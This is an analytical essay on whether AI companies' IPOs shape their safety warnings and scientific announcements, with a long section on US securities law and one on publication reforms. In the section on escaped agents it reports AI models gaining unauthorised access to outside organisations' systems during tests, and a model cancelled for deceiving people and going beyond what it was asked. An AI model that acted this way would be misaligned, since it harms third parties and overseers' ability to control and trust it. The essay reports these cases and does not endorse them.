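When people complain that AI companies announce results nobody can reproduce, they usually mean boasts. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI presented o3, which later did most of the diagnosing in Microsoft's system. Its most striking result was on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that are easy for people but had been hard for AI. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, o3 solved 75.7% of them within the benchmark's cost limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing.

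OpenAI released a model called o3 the following April. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting, the testers got results for fewer than half of the tasks before using up a budget of more than $50,000. Marcus wrote in *OpenAI’s dirty December o3 demo doesn’t readily replicate* that he was getting "Theranos vibes". He also cited a mathematics test on which OpenAI reported 32% for a smaller model, o3-mini, while the research group Epoch AI measured 11%.

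OpenAI answered that the released o3 was not the version that had earned the December score. The comparison with Theranos fails because ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, had tested the earlier version itself, and it did solve the puzzles. But OpenAI's answer confirms Marcus's main point, because customers who had watched the demonstration got a weaker model under the same name, and nobody outside OpenAI could repeat the original test. OpenAI was withholding detail almost a year and a half before it filed for a listing.

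### Whether alarm sells shares

In early June 2026, as Anthropic and OpenAI filed confidentially to go public, they also warned about recursive self-improvement, a stage at which AI systems design and train their successors with little human help. Anthropic called this plausible but uncertain, and proposed that all developers should be able to suspend work together, provided no competitor used the pause to get ahead. Apparently on the day it filed, OpenAI predicted that this stage would arrive by March 2028. OpenAI also treated it as a goal, because an automated researcher could speed up science, so investors could read the same prediction as a danger or as a product plan.

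Marcus told AFP that the talk of a slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing", meant to address the public backlash against AI. He is suggesting that the talk is meant to reassure people, whereas the companies are more often accused of frightening people to make their models seem powerful. The same statement is unlikely to do both equally well.

Some analysts think that fear of AI helps a listing. In September, after insiders at Anthropic had warned that AI could destroy humanity, Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said of the attention, "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow". According to Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), if AI is dangerous enough, companies and governments have to buy more of it to defend themselves. But Paul Kedrosky, an investor, said that others fear such talk could lead the White House to take a stake in the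 company. Mark Malek of the brokerage Siebert was more worried about an ordinary operational or security failure that costs money.

Some of Anthropic's backers wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings, although another thought them credible, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). At a meeting earlier in 2026, a director suggested a charm offensive about benefits such as new drugs. Amodei refused, saying, "The stakes here are more existential," according to a person present who spoke to The Information. His refusal is fairly good evidence of sincerity, because he said in private what he says in public, against the advice of people who want the shares to do well. However, Anthropic then used gloom in its advertising, running a World Cup commercial that opened with dark images, including a row of tombstones. By the time of the roadshow, Amodei had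 taken up the kind of message the director suggested and was promising an end to cancer.

The two companies' behaviour in August and September also fits poorly with the theory that alarm sells shares. Under that theory, Anthropic should have sounded more alarmed than OpenAI and had less reason to reassure people, because it was much closer to its listing. Instead, OpenAI paused some work and said that its unreleased models showed signs of misalignment, meaning that they sometimes acted against their intended goals. Anthropic insisted that a pause was unnecessary if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused it of "gambling with our lives", the company replied that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according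 to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

### Escaped agents and a cancelled model

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported that in three of 141,006 test runs, Claude had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's systems. The test environment had internet access by mistake, so Claude had not, strictly speaking, escaped. CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing* reported that the announcement came only days after OpenAI's.

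Only three of the 141,006 runs, about one in 47,000, led to a break-in, but each was at a real organisation. Neither Anthropic nor the three organisations had noticed at the time, according to Government Technology's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions*, so Anthropic could probably have kept quiet. Instead, it disclosed the break-ins less than two months after filing for its IPO. The news could be seen as flattering to Claude's hacking skills, but investors also learned from it that Anthropic had lost track of its own tests, which is much closer to the operational failure that worried Malek.

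The disclosures led the European Commission to ask both companies for more information in October, and by December it was preparing formal investigations, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. For Anthropic, that would be about $2 billion at its third-quarter pace, but only 0.13% of its value at listing. Some legal experts doubt that the law covers the incidents, because it exempts research.

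Anthropic may also have had less flattering reasons for its openness. Investors could sue if the prospectus hid a known break-in, so it is safer to release such news months before the sale, when investors have time to forget it. OpenAI had also just made a similar admission, so Anthropic's looked less unusual. Neither reason fits the idea that an IPO makes companies hide bad news, because both the approaching sale and a competitor's example would encourage disclosure.

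OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but on 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn’t quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was too deceptive and tended to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them. OpenAI had expected it to be much better at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

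Cancelling a product costs money, so it is better evidence of concern than a warning. It is weaker evidence of candour, because The Wall Street Journal had reported the cancellation earlier that day and OpenAI might have said nothing otherwise. OpenAI's listing had also been postponed, so there was no imminent share sale for the news to harm.

### An accusation that could be wrong

OpenAI warned of GPT-6 Astra's dangers and promoted its abilities in the same week. On 1 September, the company announced that the model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused some training for two weeks and would restrict the model's most advanced hacking abilities. It released the model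 two days after the announcement. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the model a "generational leap" and said he personally believed that the company had reached artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

A determined critic can explain all of this as marketing. On this reading, the "Critical" rating is an advertisement for the model's power, the pause for the company's sense of responsibility, and Brockman's remark is obviously promotional. If OpenAI had kept quiet about the danger, the same critic would have said it was protecting the share sale.

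This reasoning has an arithmetical flaw. Suppose someone thinks a company is equally likely to report its news honestly or to manage it to suit investors. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that an honest company would disclose a break-in before its IPO 80% of the time, and a company that manages its news would do so 20% of the time. If the company discloses a break-in, the chance that it manages its news falls from 50% to 20%. If it is known to have kept one quiet, the chance rises to 80%.

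Disclosure and silence can't both be evidence of marketing, because their probabilities must add up to 100% for each kind of company. A critic may object that a clever marketer would disclose too, perhaps 90% of the time, compared with 80% for an honest company. Disclosure would then slightly favour the marketing theory, but silence would count against it, because the marketer would stay silent 10% of the time and the honest company 20%. If both companies were equally likely to disclose, neither disclosure nor silence would help tell them apart.

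The solution is to decide beforehand which news counts as good. Malek's distinction is a useful start, because claims about what a model can do make the product look good, while reports that the company lost control of it do not. The table lists the predictions that follow from four possible motives.

| Main motive | Warnings about what models can do | Reports that the company's controls failed |
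|---|---|---|
| Raising the share price | More before pricing, fewer once insiders have sold | Few before pricing, more afterwards |
| Winning favourable regulation | More when lawmakers are debating rules | No link to the share sale |
| Avoiding lawsuits | Cautious wording before pricing | Published before the sale |
| Informing the public | Published when staff find the danger | Published when staff find the failure |

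A testable version of the accusation has three parts. First, a company publishes more warnings about its models' abilities in the six months before it prices its shares than in the six months after insiders are free to sell. Second, outside testers confirm a smaller share of the earlier warnings than of the later ones. Third, before pricing, the company takes longer to publish a failure of its own controls than a warning. Someone who had not seen the dates would have to sort the announcements into warnings and control failures, because a person who knew the dates could classify ambiguous cases to support a preferred conclusion.

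The evidence so far mostly goes against this version. AISI confirmed at least part of the warning about Mythos. It also recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI models during cyber tests, most of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5, so the companies did not invent the problem of controlling them. Anthropic published its three break-ins within days of OpenAI's disclosure, so there is little delay to explain. It is unclear how long OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face incident before reporting it, and the public cannot know about failures that neither company has disclosed. Many of the insiders' shares are still locked up, so the comparison with the months after insiders can sell has to wait until well into 2027.

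## What securities law requires of scientific claims around a listing

An IPO gives a company's owners a reason to exaggerate, but it also makes exaggeration riskier. A private company has few investors and can settle quietly with an angry one. A listed company has thousands of shareholders, and law firms are ready to bring class actions on their behalf. A regulator also reads its filings. If these risks outweigh the money to be made from hype, a listing discourages exaggeration, contrary to what critics claim.

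The earlier inequality can take this into account. Suppose that a false claim also carries a chance *q* of a legal bill *f*. The company pays the bill out of its shareholders' money, so the present owners again bear only the fraction *s*. Announcing early then pays when

*g* > *s* × (*p* × *l* + *q* × *f*).

In the invented example, owners who had sold half the company gained $1 billion from haste and expected to lose $750 million, for a net gain of $250 million. If haste could also lead to a $5 billion legal bill, of which these owners would bear half, the chance of that bill would have to exceed 10% to outweigh their gain. Personal penalties should deter executives more, because executives can't pass them on to new shareholders. The argument that legal risk disciplines companies therefore depends on how likely the law is to apply to a misleading scientific announcement, which varies with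 when and where the company makes it.

### A fictional announcement

Imagine an AI company called Tarn, worth $10 billion, that plans to file publicly for an IPO on 1 June. It publishes a blog post about a new antibiotic, which no outsider has reviewed. The post makes four statements:

- "Our model discovered a compound that kills drug-resistant bacteria." It did so in one laboratory test, which nobody has repeated.
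- "The model worked autonomously." Tarn's chemists actually picked the compound from a list of 400 suggestions.
- "This breakthrough will change medicine forever."
- "We expect to start human trials within a year." Tarn's own scientists expect to need three.

The post leaves out that the model found nothing that worked against eleven other kinds of bacteria.

### Before and during the offering

Section 5 of the Securities Act of 1933 forbids a company from offering its shares before it has filed a registration statement. The ban originally covered every offer, written or spoken, until the registration took effect, according to SEC chairman Paul Atkins (quoted in Ervine, 2026, *Chairman Atkins Seeks Comments on IPO Modernization*). Today a company may make spoken offers once it has filed, and written ones through the prospectus and certain approved supplements. Since 2019, any company has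 also been allowed to sound out large institutions before filing, which is presumably how Anthropic could show its figures to investors on 14 October.

Tarn's post may be an offer of shares even though it does not mention them. The SEC warned in 1957 that publicity ahead of a share sale can be part of the selling effort if it helps in "conditioning the public mind". This test under Section 5 applies whether or not the claim is accurate, so publicizing a discovery that ten laboratories had confirmed could still be an illegal offer.

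Most cases depend on two exemptions. The first is Rule 163A, which Mondaq lists among reforms that took effect in December 2005. It exempts statements made more than 30 days before the filing, provided the company does not mention the share sale in them and takes reasonable steps to stop their further distribution during those 30 days. Section 5 is unlikely to be a problem if Tarn publishes its post on 20 April, but Tarn will need the second exemption if it publishes on 20 May.

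Rule 169 protects factual business information that a company regularly releases. According to the eCFR, the US government's online collection of federal regulations, the company must have released similar information before in the ordinary course of business, and the timing, manner and form must be consistent with those past releases. The information must be meant for people such as customers and suppliers rather than investors, and must come from employees who have historically provided it. The exemption doesn't cover information about the offering or a scheme to get around Section 5.

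If Tarn has blogged about its research every month for three years, most of the post probably qualifies for Rule 169's exemption. The post's forecast about human trials does not, because the rule covers only facts and advertisements. Rule 168 also covers forecasts, but only for companies that already report to the SEC. If Tarn has never published any biology, or its investor relations office writes the post, the exemption may not cover any of the post. Because the exemption depends on past practice, a company that has always exaggerated is in a better position than one that starts shortly before an IPO.

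Anthropic's dates fit these rules closely. It announced its enzyme on 23 September and filed publicly on 26 October, 33 days later. SEC staff do not treat a confidential draft as a filing under Section 5, so the announcement fell three days outside the 30-day window. The timing may be luck, since the leak about the company's laboratory is enough to explain the date. Without Rule 163A, Anthropic might have struggled to claim that the announcement was routine, because it introduced a research group formed only that spring. The company's post about scorpion venom came six days before the filing and presumably relied on Rule 169. By then Anthropic could cite several earlier biology posts as precedent.

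Anthropic's 1 June notice shows how a company writes when it is plainly discussing a share sale. The company cited Rule 135, which permits a bare announcement of a planned offering, and stated that the notice was "not an offer to sell securities".

A company that breaks Section 5 may have to buy back the shares at the price investors paid, if they sue within a year. The SEC can also make the company delay the sale. In August 2004, Playboy published an interview with Google's founders shortly before the company's IPO. Google responded to the possible violation by adding the interview to its prospectus as an appendix, which made the company answerable for everything the founders had said in it.

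The SEC wants to loosen these rules. Atkins called them a "spider web", and Ervine reports that he repeated a former official's question about whether companies should have to register offers at all. A proposal from the same month would broaden Rules 163A, 168 and 169 to allow more ordinary communication around an offering, according to Croke Fairchild's *SEC Proposed Reforms to Registered Offerings and Filer Status Framework* (2026). Debevoise's *SEC Call to Modernize the IPO Process* (2026) places the plan within a campaign to "Make IPOs Great Again". Critics of AI hype would lose little if the plan succeeded, because the quiet period controls when a company may seek attention, and Anthropic announced major results throughout its own.

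### In the prospectus

The law is much stricter if Tarn copies its post into the prospectus. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, investors can sue if a registration statement contains an untrue statement of a material fact or leaves out a material fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They don't have to prove that anyone lied, and Tarn is liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors, the executives who signed and the underwriters can avoid liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care.

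"The model worked autonomously" would therefore be legally risky in a prospectus even if its writer had never heard of the chemists. The claim about trials would be risky too. In 1995 Congress protected companies from many private lawsuits over forecasts, plans and other forward-looking statements if they add meaningful warnings, but it excluded statements made in connection with an IPO. Tarn's lawyers therefore cannot rely on the statute, although courts can still find that prominent, specific warnings made a forecast harmless.

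Adding "we believe" to a scientific claim gives a company only partial protection. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong. An opinion can still mislead if the speaker doesn't hold it, or omits facts about its basis that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. The court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful but hasn't consulted a lawyer. By analogy, a company that says it believes it is the first to find something may mislead investors if it never asked a specialist.

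The misstatement must also be material, which under the Supreme Court's test means that a reasonable investor would have seen the fact as significantly changing the "total mix" of information. For uncertain events, courts weigh both the probability and the size of the effect. Suppose the antibiotic has a 2% chance of becoming a drug worth $5 billion. Its expected value is $100 million, which is half the value of a $200 million startup, 1% of Tarn's value, and less than 0.01% of Anthropic's at $1.5 trillion. The same false sentence could therefore ruin a small biotechnology company in court and cost Anthropic nothing. Anthropic's investors would have to argue that they cared about what the discovery revealed about the model, which is plausible but much harder to quantify.

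Section 11 also gives less protection to investors who buy above the offer price, because it calculates their losses as if they had paid only the offer price. Someone who bought Anthropic's shares at the first trade, for $111.50, and sold at the next evening's close of $88.30 lost $23.20 a share. The offer price was $83, so this person could recover nothing under Section 11, whatever the prospectus contained. If the price instead fell to $60, the same buyer could recover at most $23 of a $51.50 loss.

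In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court confirmed that investors must also trace their shares to the registration statement in question. This is easy for people who bought in the offering itself, or on the exchange while a lock-up kept all other shares off the market. Anthropic let staff sell up to 315 million shares on the first day, alongside 1,127 million from the offering, so up to about a fifth of the available shares came from elsewhere. Buyers on an exchange can't tell which shares they received, and in 2005 a federal appeals court refused to accept even a probability above 90% as proof that shares came from an offering. The early staff sales may therefore have deprived many ordinary buyers of their strongest claim, probably unintentionally.

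### Fraud at any time

SEC Rule 10b-5, adopted in 1942, prohibits fraud in connection with the purchase or sale of any security, including shares in a private company. It can apply to a company's blog post, even one written for scientists. In *Carter-Wallace* (1998), a federal appeals court held that drug advertisements in medical journals could fall under the rule, because analysts might use them to value the maker's shares.

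Investors who sue under this rule have to prove much more than under Section 11. They must show that the statement was materially false or misleading, that the company knew this or was reckless about it, and that they relied on the statement and lost money because of it. When a stock trades on an active exchange, courts presume that investors relied on its market price, which reflects public information. Tarn has no such price before it lists, so each investor may have to show that they read the post or heard its claims.

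Only someone who bought or sold shares can bring a private claim. Mestre, the Copenhagen biologist who said his team had already seen Anthropic's repeats, has no case under securities law, and neither does a patient with false hopes of a cure. The SEC can bring a case without showing that anyone relied on the statement, and federal prosecutors can bring criminal charges if the fraud was deliberate.

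Courts use the term puffery for praise too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on, so "This breakthrough will change medicine forever" is probably safe everywhere. The word "autonomously" is borderline. In a headline it could pass as puffery, but next to a count of human interventions it becomes a factual claim that someone can disprove.

Silence about the eleven failures is probably lawful too. In *Macquarie* (2024), the Supreme Court held that Rule 10b-5 does not make a pure omission illegal. An omission violates the rule only when it creates a half-truth, a statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. Tarn can therefore write that its model found an antibiotic without mentioning the failures, but it cannot leave them out if it claims that the model "succeeds wherever we try it".

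### After the listing

Once Tarn is a public company, it must also follow Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"). Since 2000 the regulation has barred companies from giving material news to analysts, fund managers or shareholders likely to trade before giving it to everyone. If an executive does this by accident, the company must publish the news promptly. Tarn's public blog post would comply if investors knew to look for news there, but describing the antibiotic to a fund manager at dinner the night before would violate the regulation. Only the SEC can enforce it.

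Regulation FD does not require the news a company discloses to be true or verified. It might encourage early announcement, because a result that twenty employees have already discussed with outsiders is safer to publish than to keep partly secret. But a company can show a draft to anyone who agrees to keep it confidential, so the regulation does not justify skipping outside review. After listing, Anthropic could still consult Feng Zhang about an enzyme, as it did before.

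### How an overstated post escapes

The table applies the rules to Tarn's original post.

| Statement | On the blog | In the prospectus |
|---|---|---|
| The compound kills bacteria (true once, not repeated) | Lawful | Lawful, unless the wording implies more testing |
| The model worked autonomously (false) | Fraud if Tarn knew and the claim is material | Tarn is liable for an honest mistake too, if material |
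| It will change medicine forever | Puffery | Puffery |
| Human trials within a year (staff expect three) | Fraud if the speaker knew better and the claim is material | Tarn is liable if the claim is material |
| Eleven failures left out | Usually lawful | Liability if the omission makes the rest misleading |

A competent lawyer could quickly remove nearly all the legal risk. "The model worked autonomously" could become "the model found the compound with only high-level direction from our chemists", since nobody has defined "high-level", and "we expect" trials could become "we hope to move towards" them. Tarn could avoid Section 5 by publishing the new version 31 days before it files, without mentioning the share sale, and avoid Section 11 by leaving the discovery out of its prospectus. Rule 10b-5 would still apply, but an investor would struggle to prove that any sentence was false, that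 it mattered to a $10 billion company, and that Tarn knew readers would misunderstand it.

Readers would still believe that an AI had invented an antibiotic by itself, and the published post would contain all four forms of distortion. Securities law does little to restrict early announcement, selective publication or withheld detail when the statements made are accurate. It deals mainly with overstatement, and works best when the overstatement is specific, provable and large relative to the company's size.

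Literal truth isn't a complete defence against a fraud charge. In August 2002 the drug company InterMune, then led by Scott Harkonen, announced that its drug Actimmune had reduced deaths by 70% among patients with mild to moderate idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, the disease that Insilico's rentosertib treats. The figure was arithmetically correct, but the trial had missed its main goal, and the company had found the favourable subgroup only by searching the data afterwards. A larger trial later found no survival benefit. In 2009 a jury convicted Harkonen of wire fraud, which does not depend on a share sale. He received probation with six months of home confinement, and President Trump pardoned him in January 2021. Criminal cases like this are rare, although many scientists have searched failed trials for a favourable subgroup.

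### Enforcement over AI claims

The SEC has punished companies for "AI washing", which means claiming to use AI that they don't have or that doesn't work as described. Its first two cases, on 18 March 2024, involved investment advisers. Delphia had falsely claimed between 2019 and 2023 that it fed clients' personal data into a machine-learning system to pick investments. Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000. The SEC used rules on how advisers may market their services, so neither case was about a company selling its own shares.

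Presto Automation is a closer comparison. Its product took spoken orders at drive-through restaurants, and the company went public in 2022 by merging with a listed shell company. On 14 January 2025, the SEC found that Presto had misled investors by presenting another company's technology as its own and by claiming that its system eliminated the need for people to take orders. In practice, people had to step in on the vast majority of orders. The SEC ordered Presto to stop misleading investors but imposed no fine, citing the company's poor finances and its cooperation.

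On 9 April 2025, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, a private company with a shopping app. They alleged that he had raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when contractors in the Philippines did the work by hand and the true automation rate was close to zero. Nate had never filed for an IPO, but the fraud rules also cover private fundraising. A company that exaggerates to investors therefore faces legal risk before it goes public, and listing adds to that risk.

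Presto and Nate both exaggerated how much their AI did without people, the same kind of overstatement at issue in Anthropic's enzyme announcement. But the difference in degree is enormous, because Claude did search the database and notice the repeats, whereas Nate's software allegedly did almost nothing. The authorities have chosen cases that a few internal records could settle, and none of these four required them to decide what counts as a scientific discovery.

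Drug companies better illustrate what happens when the claim is scientific. In 2015 Clovis Oncology told investors that its lung cancer drug shrank tumours in 60% of patients. This figure included unconfirmed responses, where a second scan had not yet shown that the tumour stayed smaller. According to the SEC, the company had data putting the confirmed rate at 42% when it raised about $298 million from a share sale that July. That rate later fell to 28%, and when Clovis revealed the problem in November, its shares lost about 70% of their value.

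Clovis had treated a result as final before anyone had verified it, and sold shares on the strength of it. In September 2018 it agreed to pay the SEC $20 million, about 7% of what it had raised, and its chief executive paid $250,000. Neither admitted wrongdoing. Shareholders had already won a $142 million settlement, but Clovis paid most of it in new shares, which reduced the stakes of existing owners. This is the circular payment that weakens *f* in the inequality. Even so, the settlement was worth almost half of what Clovis had raised and about seven times the SEC's penalty, so a lawsuit by investors was a much greater threat than the regulator.

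The case was possible because cancer researchers have an agreed definition of a confirmed response. There is no agreed definition of an autonomous discovery, so an AI company accused of falsely claiming to have made one could argue that reasonable people disagree about what the term means.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus mostly fits the theory that liability makes companies careful. According to Turner, its sentence about biological discoveries describes a molecular machine that "might have the potential" to become a tool, "perhaps for gene editing". In September, Anthropic had introduced the same enzyme, ART, after recounting how restriction enzymes launched the biotechnology industry, how a bacterium from a hot spring led to modern DNA copying, and how CRISPR grew from an odd repeat. Readers could infer that ART would come next, but because each story was true,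 it would be hard for a lawyer to call that a misstatement.

The prospectus still calls ART a "discovery" without hedging, and the quoted sentence does not mention that nobody knew what the enzyme did. An investor who sued over this would probably lose, because Mestre had not published first, newspapers had already reported the dispute, and one enzyme accounts for a tiny part of the company's value. The broader promise that AI will speed up biology and potentially cure cancer is an undated opinion introduced by "we believe". Amodei's bolder promise in the roadshow video falls under Section 12(a)(2), a neighbouring provision on misleading prospectuses and sales communications, but a sincere prediction about all of medicine would also be difficult to challenge under that provision.

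Accounting rules govern how a company reports its profits before a listing, but no comparable rules exist for a claim that an AI worked alone. Mowshowitz cites a Bloomberg report that gave Anthropic an adjusted operating margin of 11% for the third quarter, which on $16.8 billion of revenue is a profit of about $1.8 billion. "Adjusted" figures usually leave out some costs, such as paying staff in shares. The amended prospectus instead showed an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Both figures may be correct, but accounting rules forced Anthropic to publish the worse one before the public bought shares.

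Anthropic was unusually thorough about risks in its prospectus. It warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Its risk section runs to about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's prospectus (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Mills considered the warnings the wildest in the history of IPOs, but Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought Anthropic played the danger down quite a lot and tried to sound like a normal company.

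They can both be right. Lawyers include every risk they can think of, because a warning helps to defeat a later lawsuit, and they word each one so that it commits the company to as little as possible. The resulting document mentions extinction but is a poor guide to how worried the company is. Rijo reports that the amended filing also added text on AI safety. The SEC may have asked for it, or Anthropic may have had second thoughts. The SEC normally publishes its correspondence with a company no sooner than 20 business days after the registration takes effect, so Anthropic's letters could appear from about mid-December. They would show whether the SEC asked for the safety text, and whether it asked for evidence behind the word "discovery", as it often does when a company calls itself the first or the best.

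### Deterrence and silence

Securities law clearly affects what companies write in a prospectus, but it is less clear that it makes them more honest overall. Companies may respond to liability for one document by exaggerating in another. Anthropic's hedged prospectus and bold blog post fit Lang and Lundholm's finding that companies disclosed more only where the legal risk was low.

Other pressures on Anthropic are also weak. Anthropic gave its seven founders a special share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to the cover of its prospectus, so other shareholders can't easily replace them. Suing companies in general could also become harder. A 2025 SEC policy lets companies use arbitration with their investors, according to Armstrong Teasdale's *Setting the Tone*, and private arbitration usually prevents shareholders from suing as a group. Corso (2026), in *SEC's Atkins Floats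 Litigation 'Safe Harbor' For Public Cos*, reports that in February Atkins also suggested protecting companies from some suits over what they fail to disclose. Both changes would reduce *q*, the chance of a legal bill. Ertimur and colleagues found more inflated accounts at newly listed companies with a low risk of lawsuits, so weaker litigation may well mean more exaggeration.

Legal caution can also suppress information that scientists want. A company that publishes nothing about a failed experiment usually breaks no rule, but one that describes three of its ten failures has to worry that a lawyer will ask about the other seven. An email in which a researcher doubts a colleague's result is good science, but it is also evidence that the company knew of a problem. A cautious legal department will therefore prefer short papers and few emails. Such caution might explain why Exscientia left its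 abandoned drug out of an update full of good news, though nobody outside the company knows the reason.

Anthropic has shown little sign of this so far. It disclosed its agents' break-ins after filing confidentially, and in August it reported that none of its 90 designs for one protein had worked. Such disclosures make sense for a company afraid of lawsuits, because investors who have read about the failures cannot claim that the company hid them. The risk of silence is greater for results that nobody outside the company expects. Anthropic could ignore the other 18 reports from its enzyme search indefinitely without breaching any of these rules.

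## Publication practices that could reduce distortion

Securities law does not address most distortion in published results. Medical researchers have struggled with the same problem for decades. They responded mainly with publishing rules, and they have measured how well some of those rules work.

### Registering a trial in advance

Researchers register a clinical trial by entering their plan in a public database before they have results. The entry names the primary outcome, the measure by which they will judge the treatment. Without this record, a team that measures ten things can report the one that improved and present it as the purpose of the trial. Registration is meant to reduce selective publication of both whole trials and outcomes within a trial.

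In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only two of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in advance and none of the earlier ones.

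Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers had been free to pick an outcome afterwards, they could have claimed success in about half of the trials, close to the old rate.

The two groups of trials were not alike, though. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, which a drug can change more easily than it can prevent deaths. Only four of the later trials used such a measure. Without these trials, based on a rough sorting of the published list, the success rate still falls from 7 in 14 to 1 in 21. But ordinary heart care had also improved, so new treatments had less to add, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall, and their data could not show it, because all the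 registered trials were in the later group.

Other comparisons of registered and unregistered trials have had mixed results. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration*, a 2018 study, found that 89% of unregistered trials reported favourable findings, compared with 64% of registered ones, but only 35 trials were unregistered. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials*, a 2009 study of new cancer drugs, found no such difference. It suggested that companies may have been quicker to register the trials they expected to succeed. Registration probably reduces selective reporting, but there is little reason to expect a fall from 57% to 8% elsewhere.

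### Reporting results by law

Registration shows that a trial exists, but the researchers can still withhold the result. A 2007 US law therefore requires the results of many trials to be posted in the public registry within a year of the last patient's final measurement for the primary outcome. Detailed rules did not take effect until 2017.

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.Gov*, checked the 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Only 41% had reported on time, and 64% had reported at all. The Food and Drug Administration could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day for each late trial, or over $15 million a day for the 1,523 trials still unreported, but DeVito and colleagues saw no sign that it had taken any action.

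Companies complied with the reporting law better than universities did. After adjustment for other differences, a company's odds of reporting on time were about three times those of sponsors outside both industry and the US government. The government's own trials had the lowest rate of on-time reporting, at 31%. Sponsors with many trials also did far better than those with few, so much of the problem was probably a lack of staff and routine rather than a wish to hide results. But once a trial was overdue, a company was more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported, possibly because companies sometimes withhold results deliberately, while universities mostly forget to report them.

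According to the FDA (2026), 29.6% of the trials that the law very probably covers still have no results in the registry. On 30 March it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said they had an ethical obligation to publish "regardless of the data’s influence on the company’s share price". In 2019 the share of trials without results was 36%, so progress has been slow, though the two counts may not be comparable.

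Sponsors often ignore the law that requires them to report clinical trial results by a deadline, but because the law exists, DeVito and colleagues could list the overdue trials and rank the sponsors. Nobody could make such a list for AI companies, because they have no equivalent law.

### Declaring financial interests

More than 5,400 medical journals use a standard form on which authors declare financial interests, including shares and stock options. *Effect of revealing authors' conflicts of interests in peer review* (John, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2019) tested whether this information changes what reviewers think. For 1,480 manuscripts sent to an emergency medicine journal, the researchers randomly chose which reviewers saw the authors' declarations.

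Reviewers who saw the declarations gave an average score of 2.74 out of 5, and those who did not gave 2.70. Where authors had declared a conflict, reviewers who saw the declaration gave slightly higher scores than those who did not (2.96 against 2.85), but the difference could easily be due to chance. The reviewers had said that they considered conflicts important and could correct for them. But *Conflict of interest in the peer review process*, a survey of published reviews, found that at most 2% of reviewers commented on a study's funding or its authors' interests.

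A statement of shareholdings in each AI paper is unlikely to make reviewers stricter, and many of these papers are not peer reviewed. Readers already know that Anthropic's researchers benefit if Anthropic does well, but not how much stock each author owns or when that author can sell it.

The statement would be more useful if every paper gave its authors' holdings in broad bands and the next date on which they could sell. Economists could then use this data to test whether announcements cluster before those dates. The statement should also cover the executives who approved the announcement and the company's large backers, because Ertimur and colleagues found that accounts were most inflated where backers and outside directors were selling. This would reduce privacy, since colleagues would learn roughly how rich each other are.

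Companies would also have to fill it in honestly. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted more than a thousand people whom Meta says it has funded or given fellowships, but found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledge its money. Comparing people with papers is crude, but most funded researchers write at least one paper. Bak-Coleman and colleagues blame lax habits in the field rather than deliberate concealment.

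### Remedies for AI companies

Companies already do parts of most of these things, usually for one project at a time.

| Remedy | Distortion it targets | Existing example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks before announcement | Early announcement, overstated claim | Anthropic's protein designs; OpenAI's o3 puzzle score | Delay |
| Release of data, prompts and logs | Withheld detail, overstated autonomy | Anthropic's protein designs; Google DeepMind's crystal structures | Trade secrets, possible misuse |
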